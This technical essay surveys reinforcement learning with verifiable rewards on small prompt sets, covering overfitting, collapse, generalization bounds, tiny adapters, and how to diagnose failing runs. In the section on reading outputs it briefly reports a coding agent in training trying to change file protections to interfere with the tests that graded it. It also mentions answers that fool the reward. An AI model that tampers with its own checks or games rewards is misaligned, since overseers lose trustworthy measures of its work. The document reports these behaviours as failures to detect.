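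*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports a single run in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B made 20 passes through the MATH training set. After the fifth pass, its success rate on training problems rose from 68.7% to 77.1%, while its validation score stayed at around 72%. The later passes wasted compute but did not lower the validation score, which is consistent with the limit of 25.

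### When a small set ends in collapse

A run on few prompts can overfit, which leaves training reward high, but it can also collapse. In *Learning from Less*, Bauer, Walshe and colleagues (2026) trained a LoRA adapter for Qwen3-4B on counting problems. With 100 easy problems, validation reward rose to 0.89 by step 150 and then fell to 0.59 by step 300, while gradients spiked to more than 850 times their normal size. Test accuracy ended at 21.9%, down from 31.3% before training.

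The run that collapsed had used each problem fewer than 30 times, so heavy reuse is unlikely to have caused the collapse. Runs with 200 easy problems, or with 100 problems of mixed difficulty, remained stable. Bauer and colleagues conclude that variety in difficulty can make up for a small set. However, they ran each setting only once, so the one collapse could be due to chance.

The reward may also have contributed, because it included small bonuses for format and penalties for extra reasoning steps. Once the model solves nearly every easy problem, these bonuses and penalties determine most advantages, and group normalization makes those advantages as large as ones based on correctness, as it does with length penalties. A larger or harder prompt set would delay that point.

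### Lower entropy with few prompts

Training usually lowers entropy, and Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *HEALing Entropy Collapse* that it settled at a much lower level with 32 prompts than with 1,000 in medicine, physics and code. They attribute the difference to the model overfitting a few of its own answers.

However, the runs with 32 prompts did not break down. Qwen3-4B-Base still learned a lot, although low entropy may have limited its gains. It improved from 38.5% to 49.2% in medicine, compared with 56.7% after training on 1,000 prompts, and from 31.4% to 42.6% in physics, close to the 44.6% it reached with 1,000.

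Their method, HEAL, adds 384 commonsense questions to the 32 prompts. It favors questions with a high value of

$$u(x) = 1 - 2\left|a(x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

where $a(x)$ is the model's success rate on question $x$. The value is 1 for a question that the model solves half the time and 0 for one that it always or never solves. HEAL also rewards answers to the target prompts if their entropy rises and falls more like that of answers to the general questions than like that of other answers in their own domain.

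All three models that Liu and colleagues tested did better in physics and code with HEAL than after plain training on 1,000 prompts. In medicine, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 6 points lower with HEAL than with the larger set, and a Llama model scored 17 points lower, perhaps because medical questions depend more on facts that general questions can't supply. Adding the general questions without the entropy reward helped much less, raising Qwen3-4B-Base's scores by 0.1 points in medicine, 1.5 in physics and 2.1 in code.

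### Choosing prompts that still give a signal

With very few prompts, an update can easily contain no signal. *Beyond Variance* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes pairing a prompt the model solves about one time in eight with one it solves about seven times in eight. GRPO gives a lone success among eight answers an advantage of +2.65 and a lone failure −2.65, so the pair pushes the model strongly toward a rare success and away from a rare failure. At these success rates, each group of eight answers has about a 34% chance of giving no signal, but the chance that neither group in an update gives one is only about 12%.

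Training on one such pair raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's first-attempt score on MATH500 from 45.8% to 65.6%, well below the 76.2% it reached with 1,209 prompts. On AIME 2025, the pair added almost nothing, while the larger set doubled the score. The pair did slightly better than the larger set only when the model had many attempts at each problem. With 64 attempts per problem on AMC23, the model scored 97.0% after training on the pair and 95.6% after training on the larger set.

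Pang and colleagues also changed the reward for wrong answers, and they credit this change with raising the MATH500 score from 58.3% to 65.6% on the same two prompts. But their own derivation shows that group normalization cancels almost all of the change. The 7-point difference may therefore be mostly run-to-run variation. If so, the smaller differences between their ways of choosing prompts are also doubtful.

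Training on problems of mixed difficulty also protects skills the model already has. When Cheng and colleagues trained a model only on problems it had failed in all 128 attempts, it lost the ability to solve many easier ones. Replacing half of the set with easier problems largely prevented this and only slightly reduced performance on the hard problems.

Mixed difficulty doesn't always help. On graph problems, Bauer and colleagues got better results with sets of easy problems, because answers to the harder ones often exceeded the length limit. Adding prompts without adding training steps doesn't always help either. On counting problems, going from 100 to 500 mixed prompts lowered test accuracy from 44.2% to 35.5%, and validation reward was still rising when training stopped.

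### A procedure for a limited set of prompts

1. **Filter the prompts.** Sample 16 answers to each prompt from the starting model, and drop the prompts that it always or never solves. As Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data*, difficulty depends on the model, so each new starting model needs its own filter.
2. **Hold out some prompts.** Choose them at random and remove near-duplicates from the training set. Keep a separate test set for the final result, because choosing when to stop uses up the held-out prompts as an unbiased test.
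3. **Calculate the reuse factor.** To stay at or below 25, a run needs at least $B_p M / 25$ prompts. A run of 1,000 updates with 32 prompts each needs 1,280.
4. **Track the gap.** At regular intervals, score the held-out prompts and a fixed sample of training prompts, with the same sampling settings for both.
5. **Retire solved prompts.** Stop training on prompts that the model solves in every attempt over several groups, and test them again occasionally.
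6. **Stop or add prompts** when the gap widens and the held-out score has stopped rising.

The average reward of each training batch is a poor basis for step 4. It changes with the difficulty of the batch, and it falls when the team retires easy prompts. A fixed sample that includes retired prompts avoids both problems. If $T_t$ is the score on that sample at step $t$ and $H_t$ is the held-out score, the gap has widened since the start by

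$$\Delta_t = (T_t - T_0) - (H_t - H_0)$$

With 500 prompts in each sample and eight answers per prompt, the standard error of $\Delta_t$ from sampling noise is at most 1.6 points. The gap in the 20-pass run on MATH widened by about 8 points after the fifth pass, and a change of that size would be easy to detect.

Training can continue while the held-out score is still rising, even if the gap between it and the training score widens. In the one-example runs, training accuracy was close to 100% by step 100, and the model kept improving on other problems for more than 1,000 steps after that. High training reward is not evidence of success. In *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026), plain GRPO reached a much higher training reward than a variant that periodically kept only the main component of the weight changes, but it had no matching advantage on the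 test set. If the training and held-out scores both fall, the run is collapsing, and more prompts may not help.

The argument for retiring prompts is that solved ones take up a growing share of a long run. In the 20-pass run, the share of training devoted to problems with at least seven correct answers out of eight grew from 16.0% to 64.3%. Getting all eight right once is weak evidence that the model has mastered a prompt, because a model with a 90% success rate does so 43% of the time. The same model would do so three times in a row only 8% of the time.

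When all eight answers sampled for a prompt are correct, the prompt already gives no reward gradient, so retiring it mainly saves sampling compute. Retiring prompts with seven correct answers out of eight also changes what the model learns, because it frees updates for problems with more room to improve but removes the strong corrections that rare failures provide. A team with few prompts has more reason to keep these seven-out-of-eight prompts.

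## Whether the ratio of parameters to prompts predicts failure

A model with 7 billion parameters and 500 training prompts has 14 million parameters per prompt. A model with far more parameters than data points can often fit the data perfectly without learning anything general. The high ratio therefore raises two concerns, that the run will overfit and that it will collapse.

The ratio of parameters to prompts is a poor guide to overfitting. In the one-example experiments, Qwen2.5-Math-7B had 7.6 billion parameters per prompt and still got 87% of the gain it got from the full set. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct needed at least 512 prompts (about 6 million parameters per prompt) to generalize well. A 1.5B Qwen model trained on 16 problems scored 69.8% on MATH, compared with 71.8% after training on the full set, according to *Resource-Efficient Reinforcement for Reasoning Large Language Models via Dynamic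 One-Shot Policy Refinement* (2026). What each model had learned before RL explains these results better than its size does.

### A limit on overfitting that depends on the size of the update

A different ratio does appear in a theorem. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, prove a PAC-Bayes bound, a type of guarantee about how a trained model will do on new data. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

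$$R \ge \hat{R} - \Delta\left(1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\right)\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2 + 2\ln C + \ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

Here $\hat{R}$ is the average reward on $m$ training prompts with $n$ rollouts each, $R$ is the expected reward on new prompts of the same kind, and $\Delta$ is the range of the reward. $C$ is the number of bits needed to store the compressed change in the weights. The original weights don't count toward $C$, however many there are.

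The proof starts from the standard result that, for a model chosen before anyone sees the prompts, the average reward on $m$ random prompts is unlikely to be far from the true average. But the trainer picks the update after seeing the prompts, so the guarantee has to hold for every update it might have picked. Zhu and colleagues divide the permitted failure probability $\delta$ among all possible updates and give an update of $C$ bits a share of roughly $2^{-C}$. A longer update gets a smaller share and so needs a wider margin between the two averages, which is where the term $C \ln 2$ comes from.

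Suppose the reward runs from 0 to 1, the confidence is 95% and there are many rollouts per prompt. For a 200-bit update, the three terms in the numerator are 138.6, 10.6 and 3.7, which add up to 152.9. With 10,000 prompts, the gap is $\sqrt{152.9/20{,}000} \approx 0.09$. The table gives the gap for other cases, including the update and number of prompts in Zhu and colleagues' mathematics experiment.

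| Size of the update | 500 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 456,285 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 bits | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 7,726 bits (their mathematics update) | 2.3 | 0.52 | 0.08 |
| 20 megabytes (an ordinary adapter) | 333 | 74 | 11 |

A gap of 1 or more makes the bound uninformative, since the reward can't fall below 0. For all but the smallest updates, the gap reaches 1 once the update exceeds about 2.9 bits per prompt. A 20-megabyte adapter would need more than 55 million prompts to stay below that limit.

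To compress the update, Zhu and colleagues trained a 4B model with an ordinary adapter, trained a second copy to imitate it using only 3,984 adjustable numbers, and rounded each number to one of five values. The resulting updates took 3,426 to 7,987 bits in four subject areas, with 439,000 to 2.5 million prompts. The guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 points below the compressed model's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the untrained model's. The compressed models kept 84% to 97% of the first model's accuracy.

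### Why an empty bound does not show overfitting

The bound gives a maximum for the gap, not an estimate of it. With a single training prompt, the bound is too loose to guarantee anything, regardless of the update's size, yet training on one example raised scores on hundreds of other problems. A bound this loose means only that this method of proof can't rule out overfitting.

A held-out test gives a much stronger guarantee for less work. Zhu and colleagues also prove a version of the bound for prompts that played no part in training. The terms with $C$ disappear, and with many rollouts per prompt the gap is

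$$\Delta\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m'}}$$

where $m'$ is the number of held-out prompts. With 500 of them, the gap is about 0.06 whether the update has 13 parameters or 70 billion. If a team also uses those 500 prompts to choose the best of 20 checkpoints, the gap grows to about 0.08.

Each of Zhu and colleagues' training runs used at most 12,800 prompts (200 steps of 64), so most of the prompts they counted in $m$ could have served as a held-out test. By their formula, 4,096 unused prompts with 64 rollouts each would have given a gap of about 2.4 points instead of 6 to 11.

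Both guarantees cover only new prompts from the same source as the ones tested. The compression bound also assumes that the starting model didn't depend on the training prompts, so it doesn't hold if those prompts were in the pretraining data.

### How small a useful update can be

Under the bound, the relevant numerator for the ratio is the size of the update, which can be extremely small in RL. A LoRA adapter adds the product of two thin matrices, $BA$, to a weight matrix $W$. Its rank, the number of columns in $B$, sets how many independent directions of change it can represent. For an 8B Llama model, even a rank-1 adapter has about 3 million parameters.

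Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went far below that with a method called TinyLoRA. It adds to $W$ the matrix

$$U\Sigma M V^{\top}, \qquad M = v_1 P_1 + \dots + v_u P_u$$

The matrices $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from decomposing $W$ into its main directions, and the matrices $P_1, \dots, P_u$ are random. All of these stay fixed, and training adjusts only the numbers $v_1, \dots, v_u$. Many layers can share the same numbers, so the whole update can have as few as one parameter. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, after training with GRPO or on worked solutions.

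| Trained parameters | GRPO | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Thirteen 16-bit parameters take up 208 bits, close to the size of the smallest update in the earlier table. Supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times as large to reach the same performance.

Larger models needed fewer trained parameters, in absolute terms, to come within 5% of their best performance. On six mathematics benchmarks, training 16 parameters gave a 3B model 29% of the gain from full fine-tuning, while training 13 gave a 7B model 66%. Judged by total parameters per prompt, larger models would therefore seem riskier, even though they needed smaller updates.

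Some of the GSM8K gain may come from formatting, however. In a second comparison in the same paper, which used a baseline from an earlier study, the untrained 7B model scored 88.2% on GSM8K instead of 76%, and training 13 parameters raised its score only to 91.8%. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models for the same result. All the tests were in mathematics. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the knowledge it needs and mainly learns a style, such as writing longer answers.

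Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, reach a similar view by comparing models before and after RL. On text written by the original model, the trained model's most likely next token differed from the original's at only 1% to 4% of positions, and it was nearly always among the original's five most likely tokens. They then trained an adapter on 100 problems to imitate the RL-trained model. The adapter had 0.27% to 0.49% as many parameters as the full model and matched the RL-trained model's accuracy on two benchmarks.

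This result shows that a small update can represent what RL changed, but it doesn't show that RL could have found that update from 100 problems. The adapter learned from the trained model's probabilities at every token, which contain far more information than a right-or-wrong score. Also, 0.27% of a 7B model is about 20 million parameters, which is too many for Zhu and colleagues' bound to guarantee anything.

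### How much information a reward carries

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post, calls the success of RL puzzling because a rollout of hundreds of thousands of tokens may receive only a single score. The small updates make more sense if training provides so little information to store.

Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) makes this argument precise. The update from one rollout is the gradient of the rollout's log-probability multiplied by its advantage. The gradient depends only on the model and the text it wrote, so all the information about which answers are correct enters through the advantage. If the model solves a prompt with probability $p$, a right-or-wrong score carries at most

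$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. That is 1 bit at a success rate of 50%, 0.34 bits at one in sixteen, and nothing for a prompt that the model always or never solves.

In one of the company's experiments, about 10,000 problems with 32 rollouts each supplied at most 320,000 bits. Neural networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, according to earlier work on synthetic data, so a rank-1 adapter with 3 million parameters can store about 6 million bits. In the company's tests, rank-1 adapters learned as well as full fine-tuning.

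The argument explains why a small adapter is enough for RL, but it doesn't show that a small adapter prevents overfitting, because memorizing a small prompt set also takes few bits. If every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, as on AIME, each takes about 10 bits, so 500 answers take about 5,000 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, they would fit into 2,500 parameters, and a rank-1 adapter has more than 1,000 times as many. An ordinary adapter therefore has far fewer trained parameters than full fine-tuning but still has ample room to memorize the answers. An adapter with 13 parameters could hold only two or three answers at the same rate.

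Some evidence suggests that models use the extra capacity to fit the training prompts. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* reports that restricting the weight changes lowered training reward but hardly reduced test accuracy, and concludes that good test scores don't rule out overfitting to the training prompts.

RL also has some protection against overfitting that the number of prompts doesn't measure, because the model writes new solutions each time it sees a prompt. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024) compared further supervised training with PPO on school mathematics, starting from the same checkpoint of a 7B model. Two more passes over the worked solutions lowered the share of problems the model solved at least once in 96 attempts from 76% to 72%, while PPO raised it to 80%. They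 attribute the difference to the model's own solutions being more varied.

### Earlier evidence from games and reworded prompts

Studies of game-playing agents had already tested both parts of the ratio. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on a fixed number of levels of a platform game and tested them on new levels. The agents overfitted substantially with fewer than 4,000 training levels, and to some extent even with 16,000. More training levels helped, as the ratio predicts, but a larger network did better on the new levels than a smaller one, which is the opposite of what the ratio predicts. Those networks learned from scratch, so the number of levels they needed is a poor guide to how many prompts a pretrained language model needs.

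Language models can also overfit to the wording of their prompts. In *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*, Aissi, Romac and colleagues (2024) trained models with 78 million, 780 million and 1.3 billion parameters to play two text games, using PPO and five seeds. Each game state had four possible wordings. After training on one wording, the two smaller models succeeded in more than 90% of household tasks, but success fell by more than 30 percentage points in some cases when the same tasks were worded differently. Models with 2.7 and 7 billion parameters showed a similar pattern, so the problem was not specific to one size.

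Training on all four wordings made the results more even but lowered the best score. On a fifth wording, these models succeeded 77%, 80% and 66% of the time, from smallest to largest. Adding a training term that made the model's internal representations of the same state more similar across wordings raised those figures to 92%, 86% and 76%. Held-out problems in the training format would not reveal this kind of overfitting, so a team whose users phrase requests differently needs some reworded prompts in its held-out set.

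### Whether the ratio predicts collapse

Excess capacity is a less natural explanation for collapse, because a model with room to memorize its prompts should get a high training reward, and training reward falls during a collapse. Having few prompts could still contribute indirectly, for example by lowering entropy or by leaving only minor bonuses to learn from once the model has solved all the prompts.

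No published study seems to vary model size and the number of prompts together, with several seeds, and report how often runs collapse. The closest studies change only one of the two, or change the number of trained parameters while keeping the model and prompts the same.

*Structure Over Scale* (2026) reports the result that seems to best support the ratio as a predictor of failure. It trained Qwen3-8B adapters of different ranks on the same difficult mathematics problems.

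| Rank | Trained parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 million | 79.3% |
| 16 | 43.6 million | 76.2% |
| 64 | 174 million | 73.1% |
| 128 | 348 million | 4.7% |
| 256 | 696 million | 2.3% |

However, each run made only one pass through the prompts, so the larger adapters could not memorize them through repetition. The boundary also moved to lower ranks when the batch size rose from 64 to 128 or 256, although the prompts were the same. A fixed limit on parameters per prompt would not have moved. The shift has more than one possible cause, because larger batches also meant fewer updates.

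The learning rate is a more likely cause. Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B-Base on a related dataset and tuned the learning rate separately for each rank. Adapters of different ranks and full fine-tuning then learned in almost the same way, even though full fine-tuning changes more than 20 times as many parameters as the rank-128 adapter that collapsed. *Structure Over Scale* also used one seed per rank, so the exact boundary is uncertain.

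A Stanford student project, *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?* (Gernitis, 2026), provides a better-replicated test. Gernitis trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics in 54 runs, using three seeds for each combination of three kinds of reward and six training setups (five adapter ranks and full fine-tuning). With a reward for correct final answers, the average score was 55.0% at rank 1 and 55.3% with full fine-tuning. With a reward for imitating a larger model token by token, results were also stable at every rank.

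The third kind of reward came from a learned model that scored each reasoning step, and accuracy with it fell to about zero at every rank. The trainer added up the scores for all the steps, so a response with more steps could get a much larger advantage. The spread of advantages peaked at about nine times its usual size, on average around training step 28. The responses then grew until they hit the length limit, and the model stopped giving final answers. Collapse depended on the reward, and cutting the number of trained parameters a thousandfold or more made no difference.

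These runs lasted only 100 steps with four prompts per step, so no run used more than 400 prompts. Full fine-tuning therefore had at least 4 million parameters per prompt and remained stable with two of the rewards. None of the 18 runs with the final-answer reward collapsed. If the risk was the same at every rank, the collapse rate is below about 15% with 95% confidence, but only for runs of that length.

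Other results also don't fit a simple ratio. Bauer and colleagues trained the same model twice with 100 prompts, so the ratio was the same, but the run with easy problems collapsed and the run with mixed difficulty didn't. Song and colleagues' 1B and 3B models collapsed at the same update. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* found that an extra training pass on predictions always helped a 4B agent, but at 8B it helped or hurt depending on the seed. This may be a case of greater risk at a larger size, but it rests on very few runs.

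### An experiment that would test the ratio directly

Two models from one dense family, with 1.5 and 7.6 billion parameters, and two prompt sets, of 400 and 2,000, would be enough for a first test. The small model with 400 prompts and the large one with 2,000 both have about 3.8 million parameters per prompt. If only the ratio matters, these two combinations should collapse equally often, the large model with 400 prompts should collapse most, and the small model with 2,000 should collapse least. More generally, if $q$ is the probability of collapse, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of prompts, the researcher can fit

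$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = b_0 + b_N \ln N + b_D \ln D$$

The ratio hypothesis predicts that $b_N$ is positive and that $b_D = -b_N$. If $b_N$ is close to zero, only the number of prompts matters.

With 30 seeds for each combination, or 120 runs in all, each size and each prompt set would have 60 runs. That is about enough to detect a difference between collapse rates of 10% and 30%. Zheng and colleagues' 7B runs took about 600 GPU-hours each, so 60 such runs would take 36,000, well under half of what Khatri and colleagues spent on their largest single run. The design would also need several controls:

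- The learning rate is tuned separately for each model, and the prompts give both models a similar success rate at the start.
- The smaller prompt set is a random part of the larger one, with the same mix of difficulty.
- All runs have the same number of updates and use a recipe close to its stability limit, because a recipe that never collapses can't show a difference.
- The rule for what counts as a collapse is set in advance, and held-out scores separate collapse from overfitting.

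With the same number of updates, the model trains on each prompt in the small set five times as often. A second set of runs with equal reuse would show whether repetition or lack of variety causes the failures. Repeating the 7B runs with a rank-1 adapter would separate the effect of the total number of parameters from the effect of the number trained.

### When an adapter is a sensible precaution

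Until such results exist, a high ratio of parameters to prompts is not a good reason to choose a smaller model. A team with few prompts learns more from testing on a held-out set and repeating the run a few times than from the ratio.

An adapter is worth trying if full fine-tuning is unstable or doesn't fit in memory, or if the team may want to remove the change later. Havrilla and colleagues found that a rank-128 adapter made PPO noticeably more stable on Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They also used large batches, a low learning rate and a KL penalty, which they considered critical for preventing collapse after the first hundred or so updates. They report no collapse rates, so it is unclear how much the adapter itself helped.

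Thinking Machines Lab found that adapters worked well over a wider range of learning rates than full fine-tuning did, which is another reason to expect them to be more forgiving. The best rate for an adapter was about ten times as high, so the model may learn too slowly if a team switches to adapters without raising the rate. The company also got better results from adapters on all layers than from adapters on the attention layers alone. A low rank, such as 8 or 16, is a reasonable start, since *Structure Over Scale* found no benefit from higher ranks and rank 1 was often enough.

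An adapter doesn't protect against the other causes of collapse. Bauer and colleagues' collapsed run used one, as did one of the failed BF16 runs in Qi and colleagues' tests. Adapters of every rank failed under Gernitis's step-by-step reward. An adapter can also add to the training-inference mismatch. Morris and colleagues' rollout engine couldn't run their tiny adapters, so they merged each update into the full weights for sampling but kept it separate in the trainer. The two versions gave slightly different probabilities, and they used truncated importance sampling to correct for the difference.

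## What to check when a run starts to fail

Neither model size nor the number of prompts reliably predicts a collapse, so a team has to diagnose a failing run from its logs and outputs. Logs alone give limited warning. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether monitors could tell 100 failed training runs from 200 healthy ones before the failure. When the failure was 2% of the training budget away, the best language models rated a failing run as more likely to fail than a healthy one 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When it was 10% away, they did so 61% to 67% of the time.

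In a test that allowed one false alarm for every five healthy runs, the best monitor other than a KL threshold caught 41% of failures. If 30 runs out of 100 are going to fail, that monitor catches about 12 of them and stops 14 healthy ones, so an alarm is a reason to investigate before changing the recipe. A KL threshold caught more failures, but 38 of the 100 runs were labeled failures because of their KL. The checks below start with the ones that take the least compute.

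### Confirm the fall with a fixed evaluation

The first check is a fixed evaluation, with the same held-out prompts, length limit and sampling settings every time, because average training reward changes with the difficulty of the batch. Khatri and colleagues scored 1,000 held-out prompts every 100 steps, with 16 answers each. That is very precise, but some runs collapse within 30 steps, which can fall between two evaluations. A smaller test, with 200 prompts and eight answers each, can run every 10 or 20 steps. At that size, the difference between two checkpoints has a standard error of at most 1.8 points from sampling noise, so a 5-point fall is probably real.

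It also helps to evaluate the starting model again. If its score has dropped too, the evaluation has changed and the run may be healthy. Verma describes a related fault in which training and evaluation format the prompts differently. From the first step, this fault produces a high rate of malformed answers in evaluation and none in training.

### Read answers and test the reward program

Reading about 50 answers from before the fall and 50 from after can reveal repetition, broken tool calls, or answers that earn reward without solving the task. Regrading them by hand also tests the reward program. If 50 accepted answers contain no mistakes, then fewer than about 6% of the answers the program accepts are wrong, with 95% confidence.

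The program should also score answers whose correct grade is obvious, such as an empty answer, a single word, and a right answer in unusual notation. Verma warns that some checkers reject the fraction 1/2 when the stored answer is 0.5. If the model is an agent, someone should also read the commands it issues. Verma's coding agent tried to change file protections, which could have let it interfere with the tests that graded it.

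### Compare the two programs' probabilities

To check whether the rollout engine and the trainer agree, the team has both score the same saved rollouts with the same weights. It records the mean gap between their scores for each token, the largest gap, and the number of tokens with a gap above, say, 0.5, because the mean alone can hide a few very large gaps.

A large gap on nearly every token suggests that the engine is using old weights or that the programs split the text into different tokens. If the gap is large on only a few tokens, that is consistent with rounding errors or, in a mixture-of-experts model, with the programs routing those tokens to different experts. Repeating the comparison with a checkpoint from before the fall shows whether the gap has grown.

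### Plot the other signals and see which moved first

The remaining signals are most useful when plotted on the same time axis as the held-out score. Most of the step numbers below come from Verma's catalog of failures. They depend on the learning rate and batch size, so the order in which the signals change is a better guide than the exact steps.

| Signal | Cause it points to | How early it appears | What else can produce it |
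|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward rises, held-out score falls | Faulty reward or overfitting | Steps 50–150 for repetitive answers that fool the reward | Different prompt formats in training and evaluation |
| Rewards within groups become identical | Loss of variety, or prompts that are too easy or too hard | Steps 30–80 | The model has mastered its prompts |
| Entropy falls steadily | Entropy collapse | Steps 20–50 | Normal learning |
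| Largest token gap grows | Training-inference mismatch | Sometimes only as the score falls | A less certain model, or stale weights in the engine |
| KL from the reference model jumps | Oversized updates or a faulty reward | Often with the fall in entropy | Steady growth is normal |
| Answers get much longer, or more hit the length limit | Growing instability, or a loss that favors long answers | Nearly 200 steps ahead in *Beyond Precision* | Harder prompts, or useful longer reasoning |
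| Answers shrink to a few tokens | Entropy collapse, a length penalty or a fooled judge | Usually late | Milder shortening is normal |
| Gradient norm spikes | Unstable updates | Often late; on step 1 it suggests a wrong setting | One unusual batch |
| Nearly all tokens hit the clip | Expert switching in a mixture-of-experts model | Before step 50 | Very stale rollouts, or a clip range that is too narrow |

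A steady gradient norm doesn't rule out a failure. In the experiments by Zhong and colleagues, reward in the recomputation run was falling well before the gradient norm spiked. In the bypass run, reward fell without a comparable jump in the loss.

Low entropy alone is a poor reason to stop a run. Verma halted a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts run at around step 50 because its entropy was low, but after he resumed it, its held-out score rose from 0.586 at step 50 to 0.653 at step 70. Verma's revised rule is to stop a run immediately for numerical errors such as infinite values, and otherwise only if entropy is low, rewards within groups barely vary and the held-out score has stopped improving.

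### Restart from before the first warning

Removing the cause may not rescue a model that has already collapsed. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* trained agents on household tasks in a text game, with a small extra reward for predicting what they would see next. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which magnified this reward in groups where every attempt failed, just as it magnifies small length penalties. In one run of a 4B model, the success rate began to fall at about step 45 and reached zero at step 85.

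Training without that division from the start gave a success rate of 51.6%, close to the 49.5% of a run with no extra reward. But when the researchers made the same change 70 steps after a run had collapsed, the next 11 evaluations all scored zero. In another test, phasing out the extra reward before the decline left the agent at 40.1%, while phasing it out more slowly did not save the run. Entropy rose again after the collapse, so a recovery in entropy doesn't show that the model has recovered.

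The run therefore has to restart from a checkpoint saved before the earliest signal changed, which can be long before the score falls. In the same study, a warning rule that combined entropy, episode length and prediction accuracy fired 73, 53 and 13 steps before three collapses. Verma recommends keeping only two checkpoints so the disk doesn't fill up. With one checkpoint every 20 steps, the older one is at most 40 steps old, so a team needs to keep some earlier checkpoints elsewhere.

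The team then changes one thing, based on the checks. If the token gaps are large, it might switch to FP16 or add truncated importance sampling. If stale rollouts are the more likely cause, it might shorten the lag or lower the learning rate. If entropy fell first, it might raise the upper clip bound. The restart should also restore the optimizer's state and discard any rollouts still in the queue, since both could otherwise differ from the original run.

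### Reproducing a failure cheaply

Replaying a single update is often the way to reproduce a failure that uses the least compute. If the gradient spiked at one step, the team can load the preceding checkpoint and replay the saved batch, once unchanged and once with a change such as higher precision. If the failure developed more slowly, the team can restart from the last healthy checkpoint to avoid repeating the early part of the run.

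A smaller model can also reproduce some failures. Zhong and colleagues ran their 1.7B GRPO experiments on one machine with eight GPUs, while their 30B experiments needed 64. The conditions that affect stability have to match the full run's. A team can also exaggerate the cause to make the collapse happen sooner, as Marek and Ryabinin did with a larger offset in the engine's weights. But an exaggerated fault may produce a different failure, so the team should check that the signals change in the same order as in the original run.

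#### Smaller copies of mixture-of-experts models

Reproducing a routing problem takes a mixture-of-experts model, and a small one from another family may route tokens differently. In August 2026, researchers at Nanjing University and Huawei proposed cutting down the failing model itself. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MoE Proxy Models for Low-Cost Failure Reproduction and Diagnosis*, build the smaller copy, or proxy, as follows:

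1. The original model processes a set of sample texts, and the system records which experts handle each token in each layer.
2. The system measures the distance between every pair of experts in three ways: by their router weights ($D_r$), by how often the router picks them together ($D_c$), and by the inputs they receive ($D_f$).
3. It combines the three as $D = \alpha_r D_r + \alpha_c D_c + \alpha_f D_f$, with weights that add up to 1.
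4. A clustering algorithm groups experts that are close together, and the most frequently used expert in each group stays.
5. The proxy receives exact copies of those experts and their router weights, with no averaging or further training.

If the router picks one expert for 400 tokens, another for 100, and both together for 50, then $D_c$ is $1 - 50/\sqrt{400 \times 100} = 0.75$. This measure treats experts that are often selected together as similar, although they may serve different functions. Still, including $D_c$ raised the accuracy of a 64-expert proxy on school mathematics from 77.5% to 86.0%.

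The table shows what the proxies saved on Huawei's Ascend accelerators and how much ability they lost. Accuracy is on GSM8K, before any RL.

| Model | Experts per layer | Accelerators | Accelerator-hours per step | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 16 | 0.573 | 93.5% |
| Its proxy | 48 | 8 | 0.255 | 48.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 256 | 512 | 426.7 | 95.0% |
| Its proxy | 16 | 64 | 12.8 | 58.5% |

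Wang and colleagues deliberately introduced two faults. One lowered the precision of a scaling factor that the rollout engine used to calculate token probabilities. In both the original model and a 48-expert proxy, the gap between the engine and the trainer shifted and KL rose. The other fault stopped the trainer from updating the weights, and reward stopped improving in both models.

The proxies matched the direction and timing of these changes but not their size, so they can't be used to set a threshold for the full model. The faults tested were also simple. A run whose weights never change will stagnate at any model size, and neither test involved a spontaneous collapse or a routing error, the failures for which a mixture-of-experts proxy would be most useful. A simpler proxy that kept the most frequently used experts also reproduced the precision fault, so the clustering may not be needed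 to reproduce it.

The DeepSeek proxy gives the largest saving, 33-fold, but the 48-expert proxy in the precision test cut accelerator-hours by only about 55%. A proxy's lower accuracy also changes how many groups contain both right and wrong answers, which can affect stability. A proxy is therefore useful for finding software faults, but the diagnosis still has to be confirmed on the full model.

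### A worked case: Verma's coding agent

Verma documents a training collapse and the attempt to fix it. Verma trained Qwen3-14B to repair about 280 real bugs from SWE-bench, a set of problems from GitHub repositories. The model ran commands in a sealed container and earned a reward of 1 if the repository's tests passed and 0 otherwise. Verma used full fine-tuning and plain GRPO, with a clip of 0.2 in both directions and no KL penalty or entropy bonus.

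In the first run, SW1, entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 within about 30 steps. Outputs shrank to about four tokens, answers in a group became identical, and KL divergence spiked. The job kept running without an error.

The first hypothesis is that the symmetric clip caused the failure by holding back good but unlikely tokens, as Verma argues in a postmortem. Clip-Cov had already helped with falling entropy in an earlier search agent.

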